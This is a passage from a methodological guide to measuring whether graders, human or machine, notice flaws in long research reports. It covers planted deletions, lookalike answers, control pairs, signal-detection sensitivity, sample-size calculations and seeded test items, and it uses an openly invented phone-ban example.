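The three graders give identical grades to all the plain deletions. A tester who used only those would conclude that all three notice missing evidence and penalize it in proportion to its importance. Their grades differ on the controls. The sensitive grader lowers the grade when the trial is removed, even though the length stays the same, but not when the redundant paragraph is deleted. The grader who follows length lowers the grade only for the deleted paragraph, because only that change makes the answer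 shorter.

The controls also show how much content and length each affect the third grader's score. The grader takes off 4 points when the trial is replaced, which is the effect of content alone, and 4 when the redundant paragraph is deleted, which is the effect of length alone. Together they account for the 8 points the grader takes off for the medium deletion.

Real grades won't add up so neatly, and the discrepancies can be informative. If the version with neutral text scores 69, below the 72 for the plain deletion, graders may be penalizing the filler as well as the missing trial. *Judging the Judges* (2026) predicts this response from machine judges that are sensitive to quality. In its experiments, Claude slightly disfavored answers padded with filler, yet preferred a complete answer to a truncated one 96% of the time. To measure how much the filler itself lowers the grade, the tester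 can replace the redundant paragraph with the same neutral text and leave the trial in.

A grader who notices only large gaps would instead give 56 to the version with the large deletion and 80 to every other version. If the tester used only the medium deletion, this grader would seem not to notice missing content at all. But a grader who reacts only when a report is obviously short could give the same scores, so the tester would also need to replace the 300 deleted words with neutral text.

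In this example, the longer deletions are also the more damaging ones. The tester can separate length from damage by deleting something short but vital, such as a 25-word sentence saying that pupils who monitor their diabetes by phone must be exempt from the ban. If the experts put the damage at 15 points, the sensitive grader will give the report 65, while the grader who follows length will give it 78.

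## Making a weaker answer that looks like the careful one

Most careless answers cover the expected points in a sensible order and cite a source for each, but they draw conclusions the evidence can't support or cite papers the writer hasn't read. To find out whether graders notice, a tester needs a lookalike, an answer that matches the careful one in length, outline, tone and number of citations but handles the evidence less carefully.

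Researchers first made such pairs to test machines. LLMBar (2023), a benchmark for machine judges, pairs an answer that follows an instruction with one that doesn't, and in many pairs the wrong answer is more appealing to read. For RM-Bench (2024), which tests reward models, researchers paired correct answers with versions containing subtle errors, and varied the style so that it couldn't reveal which answer was better. LLMBar's answers have a median length of only 49 tokens, or about 40 words, according to Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*, so a flaw in one has far less text around it than a flaw in a long report.

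### A worked example

Suppose a school district asks whether banning phones would raise test scores. Here are a careful answer and its lookalike, sentence by sentence. The studies are invented.

| Careful answer | Lookalike | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| In Study A, schools with phone bans scored 4 points higher than other schools. | In Study A, schools with phone bans scored 4 points higher than other schools. | Nothing |
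| They scored 4 points higher before the bans too, so the gap doesn't show that bans work. | They included rural and urban schools of every size, so the gap does show that bans work. | The lookalike never asks whether the gap existed before the bans |
| In Study B, which assigned bans by lottery, scores were the same with and without a ban. | In Study C, which followed schools for three years, scores rose steadily after the bans had begun. | The lookalike leaves out the trial and cites a study that doesn't support the claim |
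| The district shouldn't expect a ban to raise its scores. | The district can expect a ban to raise its scores. | Each conclusion follows from the sentences above it |

Both answers have 58 words and cite two studies. Study C surveyed teachers about classroom noise and collected no test scores.

A grader can catch the faulty reasoning about Study A by asking what else might explain the gap. Catching the false claim about Study C requires opening the study or already knowing it. A grader could be good at one and poor at the other, so a tester who wants to know which flaws graders notice should make a separate lookalike for each.

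The lookalike's conclusion had to change along with its reasoning. If it still advised the district not to expect higher scores, it would contradict itself, and a grader could reject it without weighing any evidence, as participants in Friedman and colleagues' study could.

But changing the conclusion means that a grader who already doubts that phone bans work will prefer the careful answer here whatever its evidence. Having the careful answer favor a ban in half the pairs and oppose one in the other half solves this, because a grader who votes only for their own opinion will then be right half the time, the same as guessing.

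### Four ways to produce the weaker answer

Altering one step of the reasoning by hand gives the tester the most control, because everything else can stay the same. The main risk is that the step doesn't matter, since a long report may have other arguments that support the same conclusion well enough without it. The original reasoning may also survive in a summary or a later section, in which case the test becomes whether graders can spot a contradiction. And a single bad inference in an otherwise excellent report is unusual, since someone who reasons badly in one place will often do so elsewhere.

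Replacing a source can change even less of the text, sometimes only a name and a link. The tester has to read both sources in full, because the replacement might also support the claim. The replacement should be on the same topic and look equally respectable, or its title will give it away. A grader who can't open the sources, or has no time to, can only catch the swap from memory, so the test would measure what the grader happens to have read. A grader who notices the swap may reasonably treat it as a small fault if the claim is true and easy to support from elsewhere, so it's better to choose a claim that depends on its source.

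A tester can also ask a language model for a low-effort version under the same outline. This is easy, and the result may resemble real careless work more closely because its flaws run through the whole text. But the model may write a good answer despite the instruction. It may also make the answer vaguer or, as in Yang and colleagues' test with attorneys, shorter, which gives graders an easy cue. To limit these problems, the tester can set a word count and a number of citations for each section, and tell the model which steps to skip, such as looking for contrary evidence.

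Natural pairs, in which experts have already compared two real answers, contain the mistakes that AI systems actually make. But as with DEER's reports, nobody can tell which of the many differences the graders responded to. The answer key is also only an opinion, sometimes one person's. In *CompareDR*, a benchmark of AI research reports, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a single reviewer compare 80 pairs of anonymous reports, and the reviewer called seven of them ties. Natural pairs are most useful for checking whether graders who do well on artificial pairs also do well on real answers.

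### Checking that the difference is real

CompareDR also contains revised reports, which are closer to lookalikes. Wu and colleagues took one report for each of 40 questions in Chinese or English and made a better, a worse and an equally good version of it. The planned edits mostly changed the analysis, the qualifications on claims, how the report drew its findings together, or the presentation. They kept the facts and the range of topics the same, so a grader couldn't find the weaker version by checking for missing material.

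Three reviewers independently assessed each editing plan, and the majority view settled disagreements. An AI system, Codex Astra, then carried out the plans. Finally, human reviewers compared every new version with the original and confirmed that it was better, worse or equal, as planned. (The published results cover 119 of the 120 revisions because one scoring method failed to produce a score for one of them.)

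Checking both the plan and the finished text is good practice, since a model can carry out a sound plan badly. But the perfect pass rate is a little surprising, because Fox and colleagues rejected 44% of their complete deletions when they checked them, and deleting a fact is simpler than weakening an analysis. The plans may have been very good. The reviewers, who were members of the project team, may also have known which version was supposed to be better; Wu and colleagues don't say. A stricter check would ask an outside expert which version is better, with the changed passages highlighted but without revealing which version is the original.

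Wu and colleagues tested only automatic scoring methods on the revisions. Their own method, which combines separate scores with direct comparisons, recognized 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 degradations. It was right in 21 of 25 judgments about readability, compared with 32 of 56 about reasoning. Random guessing among better, worse and equal would be right about a third of the time. The results also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers used the same reports to choose the cutoff for calling two reports equal. Human graders may not have the same weakness, but the revisions would be a good way to test that.

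AEOLLM-2, a competition at the NTCIR-19 evaluation meeting in Tokyo, used the easier method of varying the prompt. Teams in the competition built machine judges for long research reports. Chen, Dong and colleagues chose 40 questions and wrote four prompts for each, varying whether they encouraged detailed or simpler reports, and balanced or biased ones. Four research systems (Grok, Gemini, Perplexity and Mita) answered every prompt, producing 640 reports with a median length of about 9,600 tokens.

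The organizers relied on human grades of the finished reports and describe no separate check that the prompts had their intended effects. Two people independently scored each report's readability, which included one-sidedness and logical fallacies, and a third stepped in when the scores were far apart. For comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, a language model proposed a score and people revised it where they thought necessary.

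That is a reasonable way to label reports for a competition between machine judges, but it makes a poor answer key for testing human graders. The key would itself consist of human grades, many of which started as a machine's suggestion. Someone who sees a proposed score of 7 may keep it and miss the flaw that should have made it a 5.

The reports could still be used to build a better test. Each system wrote four reports on each question, which gives six possible pairs for each of the 160 combinations of system and question, or 960 pairs. Both reports in a pair come from the same system, so graders are less likely to be able to identify the better one from the system's usual style. A tester could keep the pairs that match in length and citations, then ask experts with access to the sources to confirm which report is better.

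### Control pairs made by rewriting

Lookalikes need control pairs too, or a grader who reacts to any change in wording will seem to be reacting to weak reasoning. In the worked example, the control could change "They scored 4 points higher before the bans too" to "Their lead was just as large before the bans". If graders see both versions side by side, a control should change about as many words as a lookalike, or they will be able to tell which pairs matter by how much the wording changed.

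As with lookalikes, someone has to check that the rewriting worked. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied whether machine reviewers score a scientific paper differently after its abstract is reworded. They used six kinds of edit, including adding technical vocabulary, adding words, changing the order of points and stressing how hard the research was. To check that the edits preserved the meaning, they showed people with master's or doctoral degrees six pairs of original and edited abstracts, one pair for each kind of edit.

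The 21 people who gave valid responses said that the two versions had the same core content in 112 of 126 judgments (88.9%), with a range of 81% to 100% across individual abstracts. The researchers also included an identical pair and a pair in which one abstract reported the opposite result. These two items are valuable because people who aren't paying attention will also say that everything means the same thing, and anyone who says so about a reversed result shouldn't be approving control pairs.

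One abstract for each kind of edit is too small a sample to verify the hundreds that the researchers produced. A more basic problem for grading tests is that two texts can have the same core content and still differ in quality. One of the six edits deliberately exaggerated the paper's novelty and importance. The exaggerated abstract may still describe the same research, but a careful grader should mark it down, so this edit would be better for making a lookalike than a control.

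In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model make answers wordier or terser without changing their content. For example, "Therefore, the answer is (B)" became "Therefore, the most appropriate answer in this case would be (B)". Six computer science graduate students then compared 250 edited answers with the originals, with three students judging each pair. The edited answers averaged 2.94 for overall quality on a scale from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant equal.

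A small study could produce a result that close to 3 even if there were a real difference, so Xu and colleagues ran an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out every difference larger than a preset limit, here 0.3 points in either direction. The data did, which is much better evidence that the edits were harmless than a failure to find a significant difference.

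But the statistical test concerns the average, and a grading test uses individual pairs. The students called the edited answer worse in 6.3% of their ratings, or about 47 out of 750. They also agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.73), so many of those ratings probably concern the same few answers, which a tester should drop. Xu and colleagues don't say how many of the 250 were wordier and how many terser, so the result can't show that adding words is harmless.

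Even the example has a small flaw as a control. "The most appropriate answer in this case would be (B)" is less definite than "the answer is (B)", so a strict grader might prefer the second. The difference hardly matters in a multiple-choice answer, but in a report the same change could turn a firm finding into a tentative one.

### When nobody can look up the answer

Anyone can check whether Study C contains test scores, but there is nowhere to look up which of two research proposals is more worth pursuing or whether a philosophical argument succeeds. Experts disagree about both, often for good reasons.

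Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build an answer key for this kind of judgment in *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so authorship gives no clue to which is better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were.

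At first, the researchers' preferences agreed barely more than they would have by chance. The table shows how closely one researcher's preferences matched those of researchers outside the same discussion, for proposals answering the same question.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
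| Strong confidence, after discussion, and scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion therefore helped only when combined with confidence, and the last figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark by applying the strictest of these rules to pairs of proposals, whether from the same question or different ones, and letting no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each pair's label is the view of one confident researcher after a discussion.

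To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the labeler's discussion. Often none of these researchers had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team took each proposal's score separately, as if two people had each graded one. The scores agreed with the label in 77% of the 85 pairs where this comparison was possible. The best model, Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%.

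Fable 5's score was only narrowly above chance, and the other models' scores were consistent with guessing. Small gaps between models mean little. If the 92 pairs were independent, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and the actual range is wider because many pairs share a proposal.

One identifiable flaw in the models' grading was that they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. Human graders might make a similar mistake, and a tester could check by comparing their accuracy with and without the question.

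### Can experts write the answer key for a test of experts?

TASTE's 77% is agreement, not accuracy. Suppose again that one text in each pair really is better and that mistakes are independent. If q is the share of labels that are correct, and r the share of pairs on which the other researchers are correct, the two will agree on a share

A = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Several very different situations would produce 77%.

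| Labels correct | Other researchers correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 77% |
| 90% | 84% | 77% |
| 80% | 95% | 77% |

In the last row, the researchers being tested are better judges than the experts who wrote the answer key. A perfect grader would score only 80% on that test, because their correct answer would count as an error whenever the key was wrong. If the experts share a mistaken belief, their errors aren't independent, and a grader with the same belief could outscore the perfect one.

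The researchers' discussions show why they disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A good answer key can correct these mistakes. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. In these cases there may be no right answer yet, or no single right answer.

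Expert labels can serve as the truth when the people who write them know something that the graders don't. An expert who has read Study C and knows which sentence the tester changed can say with confidence that the lookalike is worse. It is then fair to test whether another expert, even an equally skilled one, notices the flaw in ordinary grading. TASTE's labelers had no such advantage over the researchers they were compared with. They saw the same proposals and had the same time, about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. A commenter on the forum post announcing TASTE doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark is a useful measure of whether models share these researchers' preferences, but it can't show whether the researchers themselves are sensitive to quality.

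Keeping only the pairs on which experts agree removes doubtful labels, but it also removes flaws so subtle that some experts miss them. Graders will then seem better at detecting flaws than they are in everyday work. Telling the experts what changed reduces this problem, because they no longer have to find a flaw before judging it.

This also suggests how to test judgments that have no answer key. A tester can ask graders to compare a proposal with a damaged copy of it, rather than with a different proposal. The copy might, for example, use a comparison group that can't answer the research question. Experts who disagree about whether the project is worth doing can still agree that the damaged copy has the worse design.

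The same approach can work for philosophy, for example with an essay arguing that people should keep promises to the dead. The careful version answers the objection that nobody can harm a person who no longer exists. The lookalike spends the same number of words on the objection that keeping such promises can be inconvenient. Philosophers on both sides could agree that the careful version deals with the more serious objection, whatever they think of its answer. The tester has to leave out flaws that are more contentious. Baig and colleagues mention a dataset by Cooper and colleagues (2026) that uses expert ratings of conceptual arguments because no ground truth is available. Such ratings are still opinions, but they could help a tester choose arguments worth damaging.

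Results can sometimes replace expert opinion in judging research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives people and language models the same research problems, has a separate AI system run the experiments they design, and measures how much computing they need to reach a given result. Applying this to graders would mean running both proposals in every pair, which is expensive. *TasteVal* also fixes the research problems in advance, so its score doesn't measure whether a problem is worth studying.

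*TastyBench* (2025) uses the rate at which a paper gathers citations, which can be measured without an expert panel. But citation rates also depend on how fashionable the topic is and how famous the authors are, so a grader could predict them well without being able to recognize a sound experiment.

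## Running the test and calculating sensitivity

Once experts have checked the test pairs and control pairs, the tester has to choose between two formats. In a single-text format, a grader reads one version of each report and scores it or says whether it has a serious flaw. In a side-by-side format, the grader reads both versions and picks the better one. The tester should use whichever format the graders use in their real work.

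### Who sees which version

In a single-text design, no grader should see both versions of a report, because comparing them would reveal the edit. With 80 reports, the tester can divide the graders into two groups. The first group reads the edited versions of reports 1 to 40 and the intact versions of reports 41 to 80, and the second group reads the reverse. Each grader then reads 40 edited and 40 intact texts, so if one group is more careful, it doesn't read only one kind of text.

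Graders should know that they are in a study of report quality, but not that anyone has edited the reports. File names, tracked changes, and staff who know which version is which can all reveal the editing. Each grader should get the reports in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

Control pairs go into the same sequence. In a side-by-side design, graders should choose each version of a control pair about half the time. If they choose the longer one in 65% of control pairs, length may also explain some of their success on the test pairs. In a single-text design, both versions of a control pair count as intact, so flagging either one is a false alarm.

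Long reports are slow to grade. DEER's experts took an hour and a half per report, so 80 reports would take one grader 120 hours at that speed. Most testers will have to give each grader only some of the reports, which makes each grader's results less precise.

### Right for the wrong reason

A grader might mark down the edited phone-ban report because they dislike its headings. To learn the reason for each judgment, the tester can ask afterward, "What is this report's most serious weakness, if any?" If the tester asked what is missing, graders would learn what to look for.

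Someone who doesn't know which version the grader read then decides whether the grader's comment describes the deleted point. That can be hard to judge, because a comment like "a bit one-sided" might refer to the missing trial or to something else.

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured how often this kind of matching goes wrong. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents, had language models review them, and used three models from different families to decide which defects each review had reported. The list of defects also included shams, which were descriptions of faults that nobody had planted. The judging models credited reviews with finding 26 of 2,256 shams, and recognized 3,362 of 3,384 comments written to match a real defect. Error rates like these allow a correction:

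corrected rate = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the share of reviews credited with finding the flaw, s is the share of genuine mentions the scorer recognizes, and f is the share of shams the scorer credits. If p is 30%, s is 95% and f is 5%, the corrected rate is 0.25 / 0.90, or about 28%.

The graders who read the intact report provide an estimate of f. If 5% of them complain that the report ignores contrary evidence, some of the graders who make that complaint about the edited version would have made it about the intact one too.

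Graders should name only one or two weaknesses, because a long list is more likely to match something by luck. Farrag's judging models credited 11 of 282 shams when they scored only the reviewers' final reports, and 24 when they also scored the reviewers' working notes.

Stated reasons also help to interpret paired accuracy. If a grader notices the flaw in a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest, then

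paired accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

A grader with 65% paired accuracy would therefore notice the flaw in 30% of pairs. If only 10% of their stated reasons mention it, they may be choosing by length or layout, which the control pairs should reveal. They may also sense the flaw without being able to name it, which still produces a useful grade. It's best to report both the estimated rate of noticing and the share of reasons that mention the flaw.

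### From flags to sensitivity

In a single-text test, the hit rate (H) is the share of edited texts a grader flags, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of intact texts the grader flags.

Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence (*Signal Detection Theory*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), uses the two rates to separate sensitivity from strictness. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas, which follow from a simple model of the grader.

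Suppose the grader forms an impression of how flawed each text is. For intact texts, these impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For edited texts, they follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but mean d′ (d-prime). The grader flags a text when the impression is above a cutoff, k.

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The function z does the reverse, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In most spreadsheets, NORM.S.DIST gives Φ and NORM.S.INV gives z.

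An intact text's impression is above the cutoff with probability F = Φ(−k), which means that k = −z(F). For an edited text, the probability is H = Φ(d′ − k), so z(H) = d′ − k. Combining the two gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of 0 means that the grader flags edited and intact texts equally often. Strictness, c, is the distance from the cutoff to the midpoint between the two means:

c = k − d′/2 = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

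A strict grader flags a text on little evidence, so their cutoff is low and c is negative. A lenient grader has a positive c.

The same model predicts how a grader would do if they saw two versions and chose the one that seemed less flawed. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

paired accuracy = Φ(d′ / √2)

### Two graders compared

Suppose two graders each read 40 edited and 40 intact reports.

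| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited texts flagged | 18 of 40 (45%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Intact texts flagged | 8 of 40 (20%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| z(H) | −0.13 | 0.67 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Strictness, c | 0.48 | −0.40 |
| Predicted paired accuracy | 69% | 65% |

Grader B catches 12 more flawed reports than A but also flags 14 more sound ones, and B's d′ is lower. The model predicts that if A became strict enough to flag 22 sound reports, as B does, A would catch 32 of the 40 flawed ones, two more than B.

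The difference in d′ between graders A and B could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 for A and from about 0 to 1.1 for B. If their true values were 0.72 and 0.55, a tester would need about 2,000 texts of each kind per grader to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

The difference in d′ could also come from assuming that impressions of edited and intact texts have the same spread. Impressions of edited texts may vary more, because some deletions leave an obvious hole and others are barely noticeable. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads in all three language models tested, and gives about 0.8 as the typical ratio of spreads in human recognition memory. If the spread for intact reports were 0.8 times the spread for edited ones, A would catch about 30 flawed reports at B's false-alarm rate, the same number as B. The two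 graders would then be equally sensitive, and their d′ values would differ only because B is stricter.

Using scores avoids this problem. The tester compares a grader's score for every edited text with their score for every intact text, and finds the share of pairs in which the edited text scores lower, counting ties as half. This share is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots H against F at every possible cutoff. It estimates paired accuracy without assuming equal spreads. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models recognize AI-written text, calculates d′ from the AUC by reversing the formula above: d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

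Accuracy in a real side-by-side test can be higher than these predictions, because graders can look for differences between the two versions.

If a grader flags none of the intact texts, sensitivity has no finite value, because z(0) is minus infinity. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of visual search experiments, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of texts. With 40 texts, a false-alarm rate of zero becomes 1.25%.

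### How many pairs

The usual standard for a test's size is 80% power at a two-sided significance level of 5%. This means that if graders really are better than chance by a given amount, the test has an 80% chance of showing it. For a true paired accuracy of p, the approximate number of independent pairs is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True paired accuracy | Independent pairs needed |
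|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

If the graders' true accuracy were 60%, a test with 40 pairs would detect it less than a quarter of the time. A nonsignificant result would therefore be little evidence about whether the graders were sensitive.

Smaller samples can be enough for other purposes. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) found that about 50 news articles were enough to show which of two summarizers people preferred. But 50 pairs would reliably show that graders beat chance only if they were right about 69% of the time or more. Shaib and colleagues also drew their smaller samples from a fixed set of 100 articles per source, so their result shows how closely a sample matched that set and is weaker evidence about new articles.

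### Judgments that aren't independent

These figures assume that the judgments are independent, but judgments of the same text usually aren't. If one grader notices a deletion because it left an obvious gap, most others will notice it too.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran several AI review systems on each piece three times. One system found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Treating each system's 24 runs as independent gives p = 0.017 for the difference, which is conventionally significant.

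But runs on the same code tended to succeed or fail together. Across four systems there were 32 sets of three runs, and in 21 of them the system found the defect every time or never. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with each piece of code as one unit. The first system did better on five pieces and the two tied on the other three. If neither system were really better, all five differences would favor the same system with probability

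2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The result was no longer significant. Correcting for the study's four comparisons was also enough to remove its significance. Kwon concludes that the experiment was too small to establish whether there was a difference. Kwon estimates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 pieces of code, and that more runs on the same eight wouldn't help.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If m graders judge each pair, and ρ is the correlation between judgments of the same pair, then n judgments are worth about

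n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.3. If 20 graders all judge the same 10 pairs, their 200 judgments are worth about 30. If two graders judge each of 100 pairs, the 200 judgments are worth about 154. More pairs are therefore usually a better investment than more judgments of each pair.

Judgments by the same grader are related too, because some people read more carefully than others. A tester needs many pairs to learn about one grader, and also many graders to learn about graders in general. Judgments of edited versions of the same report are also related, even if different people make them.

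A statistical model with separate terms for graders and reports can account for all of this. Farrag used a simpler method for the 47 documents, averaging the results within each document and then repeatedly resampling whole documents to see how much the answer changed. A test with human graders should resample the graders as well.

### The smallest flaw graders notice

Paired accuracy depends on how much damage the deletions do, so a single figure can make the same graders look good or bad. A tester can instead make deletions that range from minor to serious and plot accuracy against the damage, which experts should judge in advance. Neutral text should replace the deleted words so that length stays the same.

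| Damage, in points out of 100 | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 8 | 65% |
| 16 | 80% |
| 24 | 84% |
| 40 | 85% |

A common threshold is 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy. Accuracy rises from 65% at 8 points to 80% at 16, so a straight line between them reaches 75% at about 13 points. These graders would usually choose correctly when a flaw lowers a report's score by 16 points, but would often miss one that lowers it by 8, such as the deletion of the phone-ban report's contrary trial.

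Accuracy levels off at 85% at the top of the curve, although anyone who read both reports would presumably notice a 40-point loss. By the guessing formula, these graders notice the flaw in 70% of pairs and guess in the other 30%, perhaps because they aren't reading. Making the flaws larger won't raise accuracy on those pairs.

With 85 independent pairs at one size, a measured accuracy of 65% could be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. Fitting a smooth curve to all the sizes therefore gives a steadier threshold than estimating it from two neighboring sizes.

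### What pooling graders can do

If individual graders are weak, taking a majority vote may help. Suppose five graders each choose correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right:

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

So spending five times as much raises accuracy by eight percentage points. The gain is smaller if the graders share a bias. Suppose the better report also looks better in half the pairs, and each grader is right 80% of the time on those. In the other half, the worse report looks better, and each grader is right only 40% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 60%.

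| Graders voting | Independent mistakes | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% |
| 25 | 85% | 58% |

The 25 biased graders do worse than a single grader, because voting, like averaging, leaves their shared preference in place.

Real readers' misses seem to overlap more on some tasks than on others. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which two people searched the same images, and when one missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. But two of the radiologists in Shen and colleagues' study mostly missed different errors.

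In Farrag's test, three runs of the same model missed many of the same decisions. Reading only the documents, the model found 62.4% of the decisions that Farrag had removed from them. If the runs had been independent, all three would have missed about 7 or 8 of the 141 decisions, but all three missed 43. Different people's misses should overlap less than those of three runs of the same model. A tester can measure the overlap by comparing the number of flaws that every grader misses with the number expected if their misses were independent.

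### Degraded translations

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long used deletions to check graders. Graham and colleagues built such a check into a system in which crowdworkers used a slider to score one translation at a time. When they judged meaning, the workers saw a human translation of the same sentence above the machine's.

Each batch had 100 translations. Ten were damaged copies of other translations in the batch, and another ten were exact repeats. Workers judged at least 40 other translations between seeing a translation and its copy, so they were unlikely to remember the first score. This can work for single sentences, but a grader would probably recognize a long report the second time.

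The researchers damaged a translation's meaning by deleting a run of words, and found that longer translations needed longer deletions. They removed four words from a translation of 9 to 15 words, and a fifth of the words from one with more than 20. They damaged a translation's fluency by copying two words to another place in the sentence.

A worker passed if they lowered their scores for damaged copies by significantly more than their scores changed between exact repeats. Someone who typically takes 20 points off a damaged copy should pass if they score repeats within 3 points of each other, but probably won't if their scores for the same translation often differ by 20 points. Harsh and generous workers can both pass, because the researchers compared each worker only with themselves. The researchers also rescaled each worker's scores to the same average and spread so that strictness wouldn't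 affect the final results.

Graham and colleagues collected about 82,000 judgments of meaning and kept about 41,000 after the check. They still paid most workers who failed it, and withheld payment only when they had no doubt that the answers were automatic or extremely careless.

Passing shows that a worker reads the sentences and scores them consistently, but the test is easy for someone who grades reports. A fifth of a 1,500-word report is 300 words, as much as the largest deletion in the phone-ban example, and the workers had a complete translation to compare with. The damaged copies were also shorter, so a worker who preferred longer translations could pass.

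### When flaws are rare

A test in which half the reports have a planted flaw can overstate how many flaws graders catch in ordinary work. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of the same problem.

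Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become much less willing to report a target when targets are rare, with no consistent change in sensitivity. The shift was larger when people were told after each image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

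If the same thing happens in grading, Grader A would catch far fewer flawed reports. Suppose A's d′ stays at 0.72, but after weeks of seeing few flawed reports, A flags only 5% of intact reports instead of 20%. A would then catch 18% of flawed reports instead of 45%. Searching an image is very different from reading an argument, but the image-search result fits Biro and colleagues' suggestion that good drafts made their physicians less watchful.

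A seeded item is a text with a known flaw that graders receive among their ordinary work without being told. Airport security uses a similar system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have caught a fake weapon, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

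Seeded items can also change how people search. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added displays known to contain a T, or a block of displays in which half had one, and gave feedback on them. False alarms stayed at around 1% to 2%, which the researchers take as evidence of better sensitivity. But with so few false alarms, a small change in strictness would be hard to detect.

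In other experiments, people's strictness changed. Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% by adding images that all contained one. In their more realistic experiment, with shapes resembling tumors, people caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as when two people checked each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

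The seeded flaws should also include every kind that graders need to catch. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os but seeded only one of the letters, the students got no better at finding the other. If the only seeded flaws are altered numbers, graders may likewise get better at checking numbers but no better at noticing missing counter-evidence.

Some seeded items should be sound reports that experts have already checked, so that the test also measures false alarms. Graders should know in advance that some of their items will be seeded, but not which ones. Their grades for seeded items must stay out of the data used to train or rank models.

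Seeded items are a slow way to judge one person. A grader who makes 30 comparisons a week, one in 20 of them seeded, would need more than a year to reach 85 seeded pairs. A quick rule, such as retraining anyone who gets at least three of five wrong, would flag a guessing grader only half the time. It would also flag a grader with 65% accuracy about 24% of the time. Pooling a whole team's results gives a usable estimate much sooner, and can show whether the team's sensitivity is falling from month to month.

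## Grading conditions and aids that change sensitivity

A team whose graders do badly on test pairs can change the grading format, hire different graders, shorten their sessions or give them help. Any of these changes can make graders agree more, or flag more reports, without making them better at telling sound reports from flawed ones. For example, training at the BMJ made reviewers much more willing to reject papers but only slightly better at finding errors.

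### One overall grade or many small ones

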